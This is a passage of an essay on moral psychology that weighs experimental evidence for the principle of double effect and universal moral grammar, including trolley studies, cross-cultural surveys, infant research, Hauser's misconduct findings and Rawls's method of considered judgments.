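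In all six pairs about means and side effects, people rated harm as a means lower. In five of them, however, the average gap was half a point or less. The researchers then showed people pairs that they had judged in the predicted way and asked them to justify their answers. The table gives the percentage of justifications with each feature, and one justification could have several:

| | Act and omission | Means and side effect | Contact and no contact |
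|---|---|---|---|
| Gave a sufficient reason | 81% | 32% | 60% |
| Gave a reason that did not fit the verdicts | 6% | 16% | 10% |
| Was unsure how to justify them | 5% | 22% | 4% |
| Denied that the cases differed morally | 2% | 17% | 13% |
| Added facts or blamed a mistake | 10% | 29% | 32% |

Most people could say that acting is worse than failing to act. Most could also identify physical contact as the difference between cases, but some of them then rejected it as a reason. One person decided that pulling a line had only seemed more passive than pushing a man, and called this view "hard to justify now". Fewer than a third of the justifications for distinguishing means from side effects were sufficient.

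This supports one part of the comparison with grammar, since people do make a distinction that they mostly cannot state. But it also suggests that moral judgment does not work in a single way. Cushman and colleagues conclude that it involves several systems, whereas Mikhail tries to fit all such principles into one mechanism that resembles the analysis of a sentence. They also use "principle" for any single factor that reliably changes people's verdicts, without assuming anything about what happens in the mind. This caution is necessary because the rival accounts also predict that people will be unable to explain themselves. Someone may judge Evan more harshly than Dennis because of her ordinary idea of intention, without being aware of it or having a moral rule about means.

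### The pooled results

Feltz and May combined 101 studies of means and side effects, with 24,058 participants. They included unpublished studies because researchers often don't publish negative results, and they found no sign that this selection had distorted the published results. They report differences in units of standard deviation, a measure of how widely ratings are spread. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

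Across the studies in which different people rated each case, the average difference was 0.87. Where the same people rated both cases, it was 0.57. Harm as a means therefore looks clearly worse than harm as a side effect. But many of these studies compared a case like Footbridge, where the agent touches the victim, with a case like Bystander, where he does not. Feltz and May separated them from the rest:

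| | Contact when harm is a means | No such contact |
|---|---|---|
| Different people rated each case | 0.99 | 0.41 |
| The same people rated both cases | 0.71 | 0.24 |

Without contact, the difference shrinks by more than half. It is probably still there, because the range of plausible values narrowly excludes zero in both rows (0.02 to 0.80 and 0.05 to 0.42). If the ratings follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.41 means that a randomly chosen reader of the side-effect story will be more approving than a randomly chosen reader of the other story about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference.

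Results from yes-or-no studies are consistent with this. When there was no contact, the odds that people would permit the harm were 2.18 times as high for a side effect as for a means. So if half the participants permit harm as a means, about 69% will permit it as a side effect. Hauser and colleagues' figures for Ned and Oscar give an odds ratio of about 2.0, close to the field's average.

Feltz and May describe contact as a moderator, meaning a factor that changes the size of another effect, but their data cannot quite establish this. In the studies with contact, the agent touched the victim only when the harm was a means, so the cases being compared differed both in contact and in whether the harm was a means. People may dislike contact for its own sake, in which case it adds to the effect of using someone without making that effect stronger. Greene and colleagues could separate these possibilities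 in their experiments on personal force because they varied force and means independently.

If contact does make the distinction stronger, defenders of double effect can reply that contact merely helps people notice whether a harm is a means or a side effect. Feltz and May illustrate this reply with color vision. You can see that an object is red only if your eyes are open, but your eyes being open is no part of your reason for calling it red. Similarly, a shove might draw people's attention to the fact that the man is a means, and that fact alone might then determine their verdict. As Feltz and May say, however, defenders of double effect have not usually thought it so hard to notice that someone is using a person.

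### Loop and the order of the cases

Thomson invented Loop as a counterexample to double effect. It differs from Bystander only in that the track behind the one man leads back to the five, so his body is needed to save them. If turning the trolley is permissible in Bystander, it seems odd that extra track should make it wrong. But if it is permissible in Loop too, one may sometimes kill a person as a means to save others, and double effect is false.

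The argument relies on a firm intuition that the bystander in Loop may turn the trolley. In *Putting the Trolley in Order*, Liao, Wiegmann and colleagues (2011) found that people's verdict on Loop depends on which case they read before it. According to the summary in *Are intuitions about moral relevance susceptible to framing effects?* (Andow 2019), more people agreed that the agent may act in Loop when they had just read Bystander than when they had just read a version of Footbridge in which the agent presses a button, rather than pushing by hand, and a moving platform carries the victim in front of the trolley. Liao and colleagues conclude that intuitions about Loop cannot serve as the evidence philosophers have taken them to be.

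Their conclusion helps defend double effect against Thomson, but it also weakens the evidence for the principle. Ned's case is nearly the same as Loop, and the model predicts it correctly only if people condemn what he does. If judgments about Loop are too unsteady to refute the principle, then judgments about Ned can't confirm it either.

People also judge Bystander more harshly when they read it after Footbridge than when they read it first. Wiegmann and Waldmann explain this by comparing it to ambiguous pictures, where what people see can depend on what they have just looked at. As the philosopher Mihailov describes their theory, Footbridge has a single causal path, from the push through the man's death to the rescue of the five. Bystander has two, one to the rescue and one to the death, and people can attend to either. If they have just thought about the man on the bridge, they attend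 more to the path that ends in a death. On this account, the fork in Mikhail's act tree for Hank affects people's judgments, but its effect depends on which branch they are thinking about.

A moral grammarian may reply that order is a performance factor. This reply is better than most because researchers can identify the factor in advance and show that it affects other judgments. *Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making* (2025) calls order effects well established in the psychology of moral decision-making and tests for them in legal decisions, in five studies with 1,023 participants. The natural way to remove these effects is to use only each person's first verdict, as Hauser and colleagues did. But those verdicts put Ned at 56% and Oscar at 72%, so removing order effects does not make the model fit better.

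Another response is to look for something steadier than verdicts. Andow tested whether people's views about which considerations count for or against an act are less easily influenced than their views about whether the act is permissible. Some results were encouraging. For example, it made no detectable difference whether the story was about "you" or about somebody called Abigail. But other answers were strange. About a quarter of participants did not agree that an innocent bystander's death counted against the act. In the stories about Abigail, 90% agreed that saving the five counted in favor of redirecting the trolley, but only 69% agreed that it counted in favor of moving the bystander into its path. The third condition of double effect weighs good effects against bad ones. If people give the same five lives less weight when they dislike the act, their weighing may partly depend on their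 verdict, whereas in Mikhail's model the weighing comes before the verdict.

### Professional philosophers

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, gave professional philosophers and two comparison groups pairs of cases in different orders. The order shifted the philosophers' verdicts about as much as the other groups', even though many philosophers teach the trolley problem every year. Verdicts on Bystander shifted more than verdicts on Footbridge, so people who read Footbridge first were more likely to rate the two cases the same.

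At the end, the participants said whether they accepted certain general principles, including double effect, and the order of the cases also affected the philosophers' answers. Philosophers who had just rated Bystander and Footbridge alike tended to reject double effect, which distinguishes the two cases, while those who had rated them differently tended to accept it. Even the order of some unrelated cases about moral luck, such as a drunk driver who happens to kill someone and one who happens not to, affected whether they endorsed double effect. Order did not influence non-philosophers' views of double effect in this way.

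Order effects can be rational, because someone may learn from one case how to think about the next. But philosophers in every group had read the same cases by the time they were asked about double effect, so they had the same information. Specialists are also unlikely to have learned much about the trolley problem from a short questionnaire.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, then tried to eliminate the effect. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. They told half of the participants to consider arguments on both sides and different versions of each story, and made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering. Philosophers still showed substantial order effects, as large as those of the comparison group. Reflection did not reduce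 the effects, and neither did knowing the trolley problem, reporting a stable opinion beforehand or claiming expertise on the issue.

A moral grammarian can accept a good deal of this. The theory concerns operative principles, so it does not matter much if philosophers change their minds about the principles they express. The 2012 result is what one would expect if people derive their expressed principles from their verdicts. The unsteady verdicts are a more serious problem for the theory. Rawls's considered judgments are supposed to be the ones people make under favorable conditions, and it is hard to imagine better conditions than those of a specialist who has thought about the case for years and has just been told to reflect. The finding matters even more for philosophers like Kamm, who rely on their own judgments about cases that are much more alike than Bystander and Footbridge.

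### Testing the act trees

The evidence so far has been people's verdicts and justifications. The questions about "by" and "in order to" are supposed to reveal the act trees directly. In Footbridge, it sounds right to say that Ian saved the five by causing the train to hit the man. In Bystander, it sounds wrong to say this of Hank, who saved them by turning the train.

Levine, Leslie and Mikhail (2018), in *The Mental Representation of Human Action*, turned such questions into a method and used it in six studies. In the first study, people's answers about two classic dilemmas supported the proposed act trees. The trees had not predicted some of the answers, so the researchers looked for explanations in the next three studies. In later studies, they applied the method to a less familiar case and argued that the method captures how people represent actions better than an alternative approach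 does.

An earlier experiment, published in *Thinking & Reasoning* in 2015, used the same kind of questions for a different purpose. Participants judged dilemmas already known to produce the double effect pattern and answered "by" and "in order to" questions about them. Their answers did not relate to their moral judgments in the way moral grammar predicts. The experimenters concluded that the comparison with language is a rich theory but that its testing procedures need revision.

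The two results are compatible, because Levine and colleagues tested whether people represent actions as trees, while the other experiment tested whether those representations predict people's verdicts. Someone may know that Ian uses the man and Hank does not, yet condemn Ian for another reason, such as the shove. She would then have the structural descriptions that Mikhail's theory requires, but no deontic rule that uses them. Or the questions may measure the representations poorly, since answers about "by" depend partly on what people think is worth mentioning. The failure to predict verdicts counts most against the strong form of moral grammar, in which the analysis of the action produces the verdict. A weak connection is compatible with a theory in which the analysis is only one of several influences.

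### Differences between individuals

Feltz and May point out that the modest effect they found could come from two very different groups of people. If half of people judged harm as a means one standard deviation worse than harm as a side effect, and the other half saw no difference, the average difference would be about half a standard deviation, which is roughly what many studies report. The average would be the same if everyone made a weak distinction of that size.

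If everybody makes a weak distinction, double effect may belong to a shared moral competence, but it cannot be a rule that simply forbids or permits. If half of us make a strong distinction, the principle could be part of a real grammar in those people, and the rest would have a different one. Mikhail's definition of a moral grammar as a system in an individual's head allows for this, but it would be a problem for philosophers who appeal to what "we" judge. It would also explain why majority verdicts on Ned are so unstable, since a slightly different mix of website visitors would be enough to change them.

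In the Moral Sense Test, people who had studied moral philosophy distinguished more sharply between Ned and Oscar. Among them, 53% permitted Ned's act and 78% permitted Oscar's, a gap of 25 points, compared with 13 points among everyone else. Hauser and colleagues reported that such study had no significant influence, but they tested this on people who had judged both stories in one session, almost none of whom distinguished between them. The larger gap may mean that instruction strengthens the distinction, or that people who already make it are more likely to take ethics courses.

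The distinction may also matter more in some areas than others. Feltz and May give an example in which bleach is spreading toward five of someone's rare books. Many people find it more acceptable to divert the bleach, knowing it will ruin another book, than to use somebody else's book to divert it. Nobody is touched or hurt in this case, so prototypical violence cannot explain the difference. Doctors and lawyers have long relied on double effect in euthanasia, yet in experiments on the subject, Feltz found that people judged death as a means no differently from death as a foreseen side effect. They cared mainly about whether the patient had asked to die.

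The difference in how people judge turning a train and shoving a man is therefore about as well established as anything in moral psychology, at least in the populations that researchers have mostly studied. People on average probably also judge harm as a means somewhat worse than harm as a side effect even without physical contact, but this effect is small and easily missed. There is much less support for the mental structure that Mikhail proposes to explain these judgments. Some evidence suggests that people represent actions as trees, but there is little evidence that the trees determine their verdicts, and none of these experiments shows that most individuals follow a rule of double effect.

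To find out, researchers would have to treat participants more as linguists treat speakers, by giving the same people many pairs of cases like Ned and Oscar, months apart and in both orders, and checking whether the same individuals make the distinction each time. If they do, we could ask how those people differ from everybody else. If different people make it each time, the 16-point gap between Ned and Oscar would reflect a slight tendency in everyone's judgment, which would be hard to call a rule of grammar.

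## Whether the competence is universal or innate

People may differ over means and side effects because they learned different things as children. Proponents of universal moral grammar expect the basic principles to depend very little on upbringing. Their main reason is the argument from the poverty of the stimulus, which Chomsky first made about language. Here the stimulus is the evidence a child gets about right and wrong, so the argument differs from Mikhail's point about how much a trolley story leaves out.

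### The poverty argument

Applied to morality, the argument runs as follows:

1. By a certain age, children judge acts by some rule R, such as the principle of double effect.
2. What they have seen and heard by then fits R, but it fits many other rules equally well.
3. A child with only general abilities to learn, such as noticing patterns and remembering rebukes, would not reliably pick out R.
4. So children must have an inborn bias toward R, or toward a small group of rules that includes it.
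5. Since general abilities are not enough, this bias must be specific to morality.

The first premise is doubtful in the case of double effect, because so many adults see no difference between Ned and Oscar. The absence of explicit teaching is not enough to support the second, because children also learn from whom adults scold and what they tolerate.

Dwyer's 1999 version of the argument starts from a distinction that children begin to make between the ages of two and three. They treat a moral rule, such as the one against hitting, differently from a convention, such as the one against wearing pajamas to school. They think wearing pajamas would be fine if the teacher allowed it, but hitting would still be wrong. Parents punish both kinds of offense without explaining the distinction, and they raise their children in very different ways, yet children all over the world seem to end up with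 it. In *Is Morality Innate?*, the philosopher Jesse Prinz says this is exactly the kind of argument that moral nativists, who hold that morality is inborn, should be constructing. He still rejects it, because parents react differently to the two kinds of offense. They are more likely to point to the victim's tears after a bite, and to talk about rules and order after a breach of manners. A child can learn the distinction from these reactions even if nobody explains it.

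### Shared, inborn and specific to morality

The poverty argument is meant to show that a moral competence is innate and specific to morality, and people often add that everyone shares it. But a trait can have one of these properties without the others. As Prinz points out, most cultures have fire, weapons, clothing and marriage, but probably none of these is innate. People everywhere face similar problems with similar minds, and often find the same solutions. A trait can also be innate without being shared, like color blindness, or innate and shared without being specific to the activity that uses it. Humans naturally hear speech sounds as falling into distinct categories, but chinchillas do too, so this ability probably did not evolve for language.

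Prinz also sorts inborn traits by how much they leave to experience. Much insect behavior is rigid. The blue-headed wrasse, a fish, has two settings, and the largest female in a harem becomes male when the male leader dies. Starlings can imitate the songs of many other birds, but they use an ability that evolved for learning songs. Mikhail's uniform rules resemble rigid insect behavior, and Hauser's parameters resemble the wrasse's two settings. Hauser (2008) says cultures select their languages, their music and their "punishable or permissible killings" from options that biology presents.

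Prinz thinks parents use punishment to attach emotions that evolved for other purposes to whatever conduct their culture wants to discourage. He compares morality to a flea circus, in which fleas toss a tiny ball to one another because the trainer has coated it with a chemical they dislike. The fleas' aversion is inborn, but it did not evolve for playing ball.

### Judgments in different cultures

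The largest survey of trolley judgments comes from Moral Machine, a website built to ask the public about self-driving cars, which also offered the traditional cases. In *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) analyzed the answers of 70,000 visitors in ten languages. Each visitor judged Switch (another name for Bystander), Loop and Footbridge in a random order. On average across countries, 81% chose to sacrifice the one person in Switch, 72% in Loop and 51% in Footbridge. The ranking was the same in every country.

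People in China and Japan were much less willing to sacrifice anyone than people in the United States, though Asian countries differed widely from one another. People were more willing in countries where it is easy to form new relationships. Awad and colleagues suggest that this is because approving of a sacrifice makes a person look untrustworthy, which is a bigger problem where it is hard to find new friends. The gap between Loop and Footbridge also varied between countries, but the gap between Switch and Loop was small and about the same size wherever the sample was large.

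A moral grammarian should welcome this last result, because the same switch is moved in the same way in Switch and Loop, and only in Loop does the plan need the body of the man on the side track. But Mikhail's model classifies the act in Loop as forbidden. In the average country, nearly three in four visitors to the website said that the man at the switch should divert the trolley in Loop, so they presumably think he may, which contradicts the model. People in all 42 countries rank the cases alike, but a grammar of the kind Mikhail describes has to sort acts into permissible and forbidden.

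Awad and colleagues infer that because the ranking is common, it comes from basic cognitive processes rather than cultural norms. *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas*, a later study, objects that they offer no evidence for this, and Prinz's remark about fire applies here too. The visitors were also not very representative. Of those who answered questions about themselves, 75% were men, 75% were under 32 and 73% had been to college.

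The replication by Bago and colleagues had 27,502 participants in 45 countries. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas, reports that people in all 45 accepted the sacrifice more readily in Switch than in Footbridge. But the evidence on how force interacts with intention, the question closest to double effect, was inconclusive outside Western countries.

Both surveys mainly reached people with internet access. Few studies have examined more isolated communities, and their results differ. Indigenous people in the Yalimo valley in Papua, Indonesia, were less willing than Canadians to sacrifice one person for several, while *Small-scale utilitarianism* reports high acceptance of such sacrifices among a horticultural population in Nicaragua.

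In *Mayan Morality* (2010), Linda Abarbanell and Hauser tested the separate principles by putting dilemmas in the Tseltal language to people in a rural Mayan community in Mexico. Like people in large industrial societies, the villagers judged harm as a means to be worse than harm as a side effect. But they did not judge harmful acts to be worse than harmful omissions, although a more educated and less rural Mayan group did. Follow-up questions suggested that the villagers had understood the stories and saw acts as more of a cause of harm than omissions. According to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, Abarbanell and Hauser suspected that the village's "highly intertwined social relations", and the obligations that come with them, explained why the villagers did not judge acts more harshly.

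This fits surprisingly well with which judgments people can explain. In Cushman, Young and Hauser's experiment, most Americans could explain why they judged acts more harshly than omissions, but few could explain their judgments about means and side effects. Of these two principles, only the one about omissions, which people can put into words, varied between the communities. We would expect this if cultures pass on the principles that people can state, but one village is limited evidence for that.

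Double effect also requires people to care about intentions. Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016), in *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions*, tested this with 322 people in eight small-scale societies, a rural Western one and Los Angeles. Participants heard stories about someone who hits another person, poisons a village well, steals a bag or breaks a food taboo. They judged how bad the act was, how much punishment it deserved and how it would affect the person's reputation. In the ten societies combined, acting on purpose or with a motive multiplied the odds of a one-point harsher judgment by five. The effect was strongest in the two Western societies. It was not significant overall among the Himba of Namibia or on the Fijian island of Yasawa. In some societies, people condemned poisoning a well by accident about as severely as doing it on purpose.

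Yasawa is in a region where, in some contexts, people disapprove of speculating about other people's reasons. Barrett and colleagues think that people everywhere can reason about intentions but do not always do so in moral judgment. *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?* points out that people everywhere judge only by actions and outcomes in some contexts. Americans do so with speeding tickets. A moral grammarian could therefore say that cultures differ in when they apply a shared competence. But this explanation works only if someone can predict the contexts in which a culture will apply the competence.

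The same participants also judged possible excuses for hitting someone. They accepted self-defense and necessity in virtually every society. In the necessity case, a man hits someone to get at a bucket he needs to put out a fire. Insanity and honest mistakes counted as strong excuses in Los Angeles but not at all in Yasawa. People in every society rejected the excuse that a man sincerely believed hitting weak people was good for them.

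The bucket story is awkward for Mikhail's model. The man commits a battery as a means, so the four rules forbid the blow however large the fire is. The model needs a further justification for necessity, or some way to weigh a punch against a burning house. That would bring it closer to ordinary law, which recognizes such a defense, but would add another clause.

### Infants, children and monkeys

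Evidence from babies bears more directly on what is inborn. In a 2007 experiment by Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom, infants watched a wooden shape with eyes struggle to climb a hill. One character pushed it up and another pushed it down. When the experimenters offered the infants the two characters, 14 of 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds reached for the helper.

Later attempts to replicate this finding have mostly failed. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, had detailed advice from Hamlin, and 16 of their 32 infants chose the helper. Lucca and colleagues (2025), in *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, organized a replication in 37 laboratories on five continents. They tested 1,018 infants between 5.5 and 10.5 months old, 567 of whom provided usable data. About 49% preferred the helper, as one would expect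 if they had chosen at random.

McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds*, explain why the failure is hard to interpret. All 37 laboratories used one method, so the cause may be the hill, the reaching, or even some effect of the pandemic, rather than the infants' preferences. Woo, Tsang and Hamlin (2026), in *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, had some success with a different method. On a video call, 11-month-olds looked more at a puppet that returned a lost ball than at one that took it away. But when the shows included puppets that acted out of character once, the evidence of a preference was mixed or absent. Woo and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis that found an overall preference for helpers even with the failed replications included.

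The dispute has limited bearing on double effect. An infant who prefers a helpful puppet has not judged any act to be forbidden, much less distinguished a means from a side effect. Older children can answer such questions, but *Early ethics*, a recent study of preschoolers, notes that very few studies have put trolley cases to children. In 2010, Sandra Pellizzoni, Michael Siegal and Luca Surian reported that most three-to-five-year-olds approved of hurting one person to save five when this involved no physical contact, a result that concerns contact more than the distinction between means and side effects. Children have also been scolded for several years by the age of four, so a four-year-old who judges like an adult may have either learned early or needed little teaching.

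Comparisons with other species might help, since monkeys get no moral instruction from humans. Hauser was a leading researcher in this field, and some of his work on monkeys was fraudulent. In 2010, an internal investigation at Harvard found him solely responsible for eight counts of scientific misconduct, according to Mole, in *Confirmed Data Faker*, and he later resigned. The US Office of Research Integrity, which oversees research that the Public Health Service funds, then published its own conclusions in the Federal Register's *Findings of Research Misconduct* (2012). It made six findings:

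- Hauser published fabricated data in a 2002 paper on whether tamarin monkeys learn patterns of sounds. He retracted it in 2010.
- He falsified the coding of monkeys' responses in two unpublished experiments on strings of consonants and vowels.
- He falsely described how he had coded tamarins' responses in drafts of a paper on grammatical patterns. He and his collaborators corrected this before publishing it in 2007.
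- He misreported results and methods for one of seven experiments in a 2007 paper on whether rhesus monkeys understand human gestures.
- He accepted responsibility for a false statement about how researchers identified the monkeys in a 2007 paper in *Science*, on whether primates recognize goal-directed action.
- He changed the coding in an unpublished experiment on whether rhesus monkeys recognize an abstract sound pattern.

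Hauser neither admitted nor denied misconduct and agreed to three years of supervision for any research with Public Health Service funding. He and a coauthor repeated the work on gestures and on goals with complete records and published the results in 2011.

None of the six findings concerns the Moral Sense Test, the Mayan study or any other survey of human moral judgment. Harvard's statement, printed in Harvard Magazine's *Marc Hauser “Engaged in Research Misconduct”*, refers to "certain of Dr. Hauser's NIH-funded research". That does not show that the rest of his work is sound, and it is reasonable to trust his surveys only as far as other people have replicated them. Others have replicated the main trolley results many times, but the Mayan result has had much less independent checking.

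### The critics

Prinz doubts that there are any universal moral rules for a theory of innateness to explain. The obvious candidate is a ban on harming people, yet cultures have approved of torture, wife-beating, painful initiations and perpetual war. The Ilongot of the Philippines did not consider a boy a man until he had taken the head of an innocent person from the next village. One might object that the ban always exists but other reasons can override it. Prinz replies that if a culture may override it for any reason, the rule amounts to "avoid harm except when it is all right not to", and a rule of that form would hold for any verb.

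This is a good objection to a ban with an open list of exceptions. But Barrett and colleagues' results suggest that the list is not quite open, since very different societies agreed that self-defense and necessity count as exceptions and that sincere disagreement is no excuse. Mikhail has also compared criminal codes and argued that legal systems allow much the same justifications for homicide. Prinz can still explain this agreement without an inborn rule. A group does not survive for long if its members may kill one another without reason, and a group that punished self-defense would not do much better.

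The philosopher Kim Sterelny accepts that moral thinking develops reliably and is probably an adaptation. In *Moral Nativism: A Sceptical Response* (2010), he attributes this reliability to the way adults organize the world in which children learn. They tell stories with morals, settle quarrels aloud and arrange games that need rules. If he is right, children get richer evidence about morality than about grammar, since parents seldom use stories to teach grammar. Sterelny adds that theories of an inborn moral module do not plausibly explain what explicit moral judgments are for.

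Emmanuel Dupoux and Pierre Jacob criticized the comparison between morality and language in a 2007 appraisal in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*. They asked whether moral competence is modular, whether it has a hierarchical grammatical structure and whether moral diversity comes from parameters, and concluded that formal grammatical concepts are of limited value on all three questions. The question about parameters is hard to answer without a list of them.

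Hauser, Young and Cushman replied to Prinz and another critic, Ron Mallon, in *On Misreading the Linguistic Analogy* (2008). They argued that the comparison with language is a source of research questions and does not commit them to the view that morality resembles language in every respect. This fairly describes much of their earlier paper, in which they ask more questions than they answer. But the critics were mostly denying that there is evidence for an inborn faculty, and raising research questions does not provide that evidence.

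### How a few examples can teach a narrow rule

Shaun Nichols and his colleagues dispute the third premise of the poverty argument in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (2016). They argue that children could learn narrow moral rules from a few examples by the same statistical reasoning that helps them learn words. A child who hears "dog" several times, always about Dalmatians, has some reason to think that it means Dalmatian, because if it meant any dog, other breeds would probably have come up.

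Suppose a nursery has either the narrow rule "Don't knock down another child's tower of blocks" or the broad rule "Don't let another child's tower of blocks fall", which also forbids standing by. Suppose also that there are ten kinds of incident, five in which a child knocks a tower down and five in which a child could have saved one but didn't. The narrow rule forbids the first five and the broad rule forbids all ten. If the teacher's rebukes are a random sample of what the rule forbids, the probability that a rebuke is for a particular kind of knocking down is 1/5 under the narrow rule and 1/10 under the broad one. By Bayes' theorem, each rebuke for knocking down a tower therefore doubles the odds that the rule is the narrow one.

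Suppose also that the child starts out thinking that the broad rule is four times as likely. After *n* rebukes, all for knocking towers down:

odds of narrow to broad = (1/4) × 2^n

| Rebukes | Odds of narrow to broad | Probability of the narrow rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| 1 | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| 2 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 5 | 8 to 1 | 89% |

After five rebukes the child is fairly sure that standing by is allowed, although nobody has said so. If the teacher then scolds somebody for standing by, the child can reject the narrow rule, because it gives that event a probability of zero. The same reasoning would explain the Mayan result. In a village where adults regularly blame people for failing to help, children would not learn to treat omissions more leniently than actions.

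The calculation depends on the rebukes being a fair sample of what is forbidden. If the child thinks that teachers notice a tower being knocked down but not a child who stands by, the absence of rebukes for standing by means much less. It also helps less with double effect than with omissions. A child would have to see adults condemn harm as a means and excuse equal harm as a side effect of a greater good, and toddlers do not often get the chance to save five people. (A painful vaccination is perhaps the nearest thing, since the pain is a side effect.)

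The child must also be able to think of both rules before the evidence can favor either. A child who could not tell doing from allowing, or a means from a side effect, would never consider a rule that depended on the difference. So the learning account still needs something inborn, though it is the ability to draw these distinctions rather than the rules themselves. But Cushman and Young's stories about bowling balls and theatergoers suggest that the distinctions are part of our general understanding of action. If so, the fifth step of the poverty argument fails even if something like the fourth is true.

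### What language models can show

A large language model has no inborn moral faculty, so it might seem to settle whether morality is learnable. If a model trained on text agrees with people about new cases, then text contains enough evidence for some general learner to pick up the pattern, which refutes the claim that no amount of evidence could be enough.

The poverty argument, however, is about the amount of evidence a child gets. A child who hears 20,000 words a day for ten years hears about 73 million. Meta trained Llama 3, released in 2024, on more than 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), roughly 200,000 times as many. Unlike what a child typically hears, that text includes philosophy papers, exam answers and arguments about the trolley problem, and a model that distinguishes Ned from Oscar may have been trained on Mikhail's own explanation.

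A fairer test would train a small model on only as many words as a child hears, with every mention of trolleys and double effect removed. Researchers in the BabyLM challenge already train models on 100 million words or fewer to study how much grammar they acquire. If such a model distinguished means from side effects, the second and third premises would be much harder to defend. We would learn much less if it failed, because children also have experiences the model lacks, such as seeing the faces of people they have hurt and feeling ashamed when they are caught.

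### Which claim the defense needs

According to the defense of intricate principles, a principle may be complicated because it describes a complicated mental system. The system does not have to be innate. The rule about "than Joe's" is real and intricate, even though no baby is born with it and French speakers do without it. The system also does not have to be specific to morality. If double effect reflects our general ideas about intention, an accurate description of those ideas will still have many conditions, although most of them will belong in a theory of action. The failure of the poverty argument would therefore damage universal moral grammar but not this defense.

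The defense does need the competence to be shared by the people whose judgments the principle is supposed to describe. A philosopher who claimed only to describe her own moral grammar, as a linguist may describe a single speaker's dialect, would need nobody's agreement. But philosophers who write about what "we" think need other people to judge as they do, and if "we" means human beings, that includes people in Yasawa as well as Boston. There is good evidence that people share the ranking of Switch, Loop and Footbridge, but poor evidence that they share double effect as Mikhail states it, because in the average country most people accept the act in Loop.

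## From accurate description to justified principle

Suppose the evidence had turned out better for double effect, so that nearly everybody in every country condemned Ned and excused Oscar, and further experiments confirmed that people's act trees determine their verdicts. In the 1970s, R. M. Hare and Peter Singer argued that knowing how people judge would not tell us how anyone ought to act.

### The objection from Hare and Singer

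Hare made the objection in a 1973 review of *A Theory of Justice*. Like Nagel in the same year, he contrasted morality with language, where native speakers' intuitions settle what is correct. If people in western Pennsylvania say "the car needs washed" and hear nothing odd in it, it is correct in their dialect, and they can't all be wrong about that. Shared moral judgments don't settle what is right in this way. If everybody in a slaveholding town thinks slavery is permissible, a survey of the town would show only that they think so. Hare complained that Rawls, by testing his principles against judgments he expected his readers to share, made the correctness of a moral view depend on their agreement, which is a kind of subjectivism.

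Hare accepted appeals to intuition about what moral words mean, because he thought that competent speakers know how to use them. On his account, someone who says "you ought to push him" commits herself to the same prescription in every similar case, including one in which she is the man on the bridge. Speakers have authority over this because it is a fact about the word "ought", but that authority does not extend to whether one ought to push.

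Singer's objection, in "Sidgwick and Reflective Equilibrium" (1974), concerns whose judgments count. He agreed that a theory of how people judge should match their judgments, but argued that if we test a theory of what to do in the same way, its validity will vary with whose judgments we use. A principle could be valid in Boston and invalid in Yasawa, and neither community could be mistaken. Singer also suspected that many of our judgments come from discarded religions and outdated customs, but his objection does not depend on this.

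We can state the problem as a gap in a short argument:

1. Everyone's moral grammar contains the principle of double effect.
2. Therefore, it is wrong to push the man off the bridge.

The conclusion does not follow without a premise that links what people's grammar contains to what is wrong. There are at least three candidates:

- **Constitution:** An act is wrong if, and because, people's moral grammar forbids it.
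- **Reliability:** The verdicts of people's moral grammar are usually correct.
- **Default:** A person may reasonably rely on the principles behind her considered judgments until she finds a reason not to.

Hare and Singer attack Constitution, which is the premise that would make ethics most like linguistics. Mikhail's reply is that Rawls never needed it.

### The presumption in Rawls's 1951 paper

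Mikhail bases his reply on Rawls's first published paper, "Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics" (1951), in which the theorist first looks for principles that yield a certain class of judgments and only then asks whether anyone should accept those principles. On this reading, Hare and Singer mistook a description of the sense of justice for an argument that its principles are true. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews suggests that this reading may be the most controversial theme of Mikhail's book, since it makes the early Rawls a moral psychologist and Mikhail's replies to the critics depend on it.

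Rawls connects the two stages by choosing the judgments carefully. They must come from competent judges, who are reasonably intelligent, know the ordinary facts of life, are aware of their own biases and can imagine other people's interests sympathetically. The judge must have nothing to gain or fear from her verdict. She must have looked into the facts, feel certain and hold the same opinion later, and other competent judges must tend to agree with her. Her judgment must also be intuitive, which in Mikhail's words means "not determined by the systematic and conscious use of ethical principles" (quoted in Carchidi 2019, *The Nature of Morals*). This condition is there because a utilitarian who works out her verdicts from utilitarianism will naturally agree with it, so her agreement is no evidence for it.

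Rawls thought that if a short set of principles yields all these judgments, we should presume that the principles are reasonable. They account for what sensible people conclude when the usual causes of error are absent, so anyone who rejects them owes us a reason. But he did not think this was enough, and he also asked whether competent people would accept the principles after discussing them openly, whether the principles could settle cases on which people disagreed, and whether people who saw a conflict between the principles and a considered judgment would sometimes become convinced that the judgment was wrong.

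Rawls has a good answer to the charge of subjectivism. He treats competent judges' approval as a reason for confidence that an act is right, not as the definition of a right act, and that confidence can be mistaken.

It is much less clear that double effect has earned the presumption. In his paper, Rawls requires an actual conflict of interests, which excludes all judgments about hypothetical cases, including every trolley case, and he prefers cases that are likely to arise in ordinary life. Verdicts on Ned also fail his condition of stability, since small majorities in different samples have gone opposite ways. Mikhail can still reply that strange cases, like optical illusions, help to show how a mental system works. But Rawls trusted the principles because they explained judgments made under favorable conditions, and explaining a judgment, like explaining an illusion, does not show that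 it is correct.

### Considered judgments and reliable ones

Rawls's conditions remove some sources of error, such as fear, haste and self-interest, but the judgments that remain may still be inaccurate. A thermometer in the shade gives steadier readings than one in the sun, but if its scale is misprinted, the readings will still be wrong.

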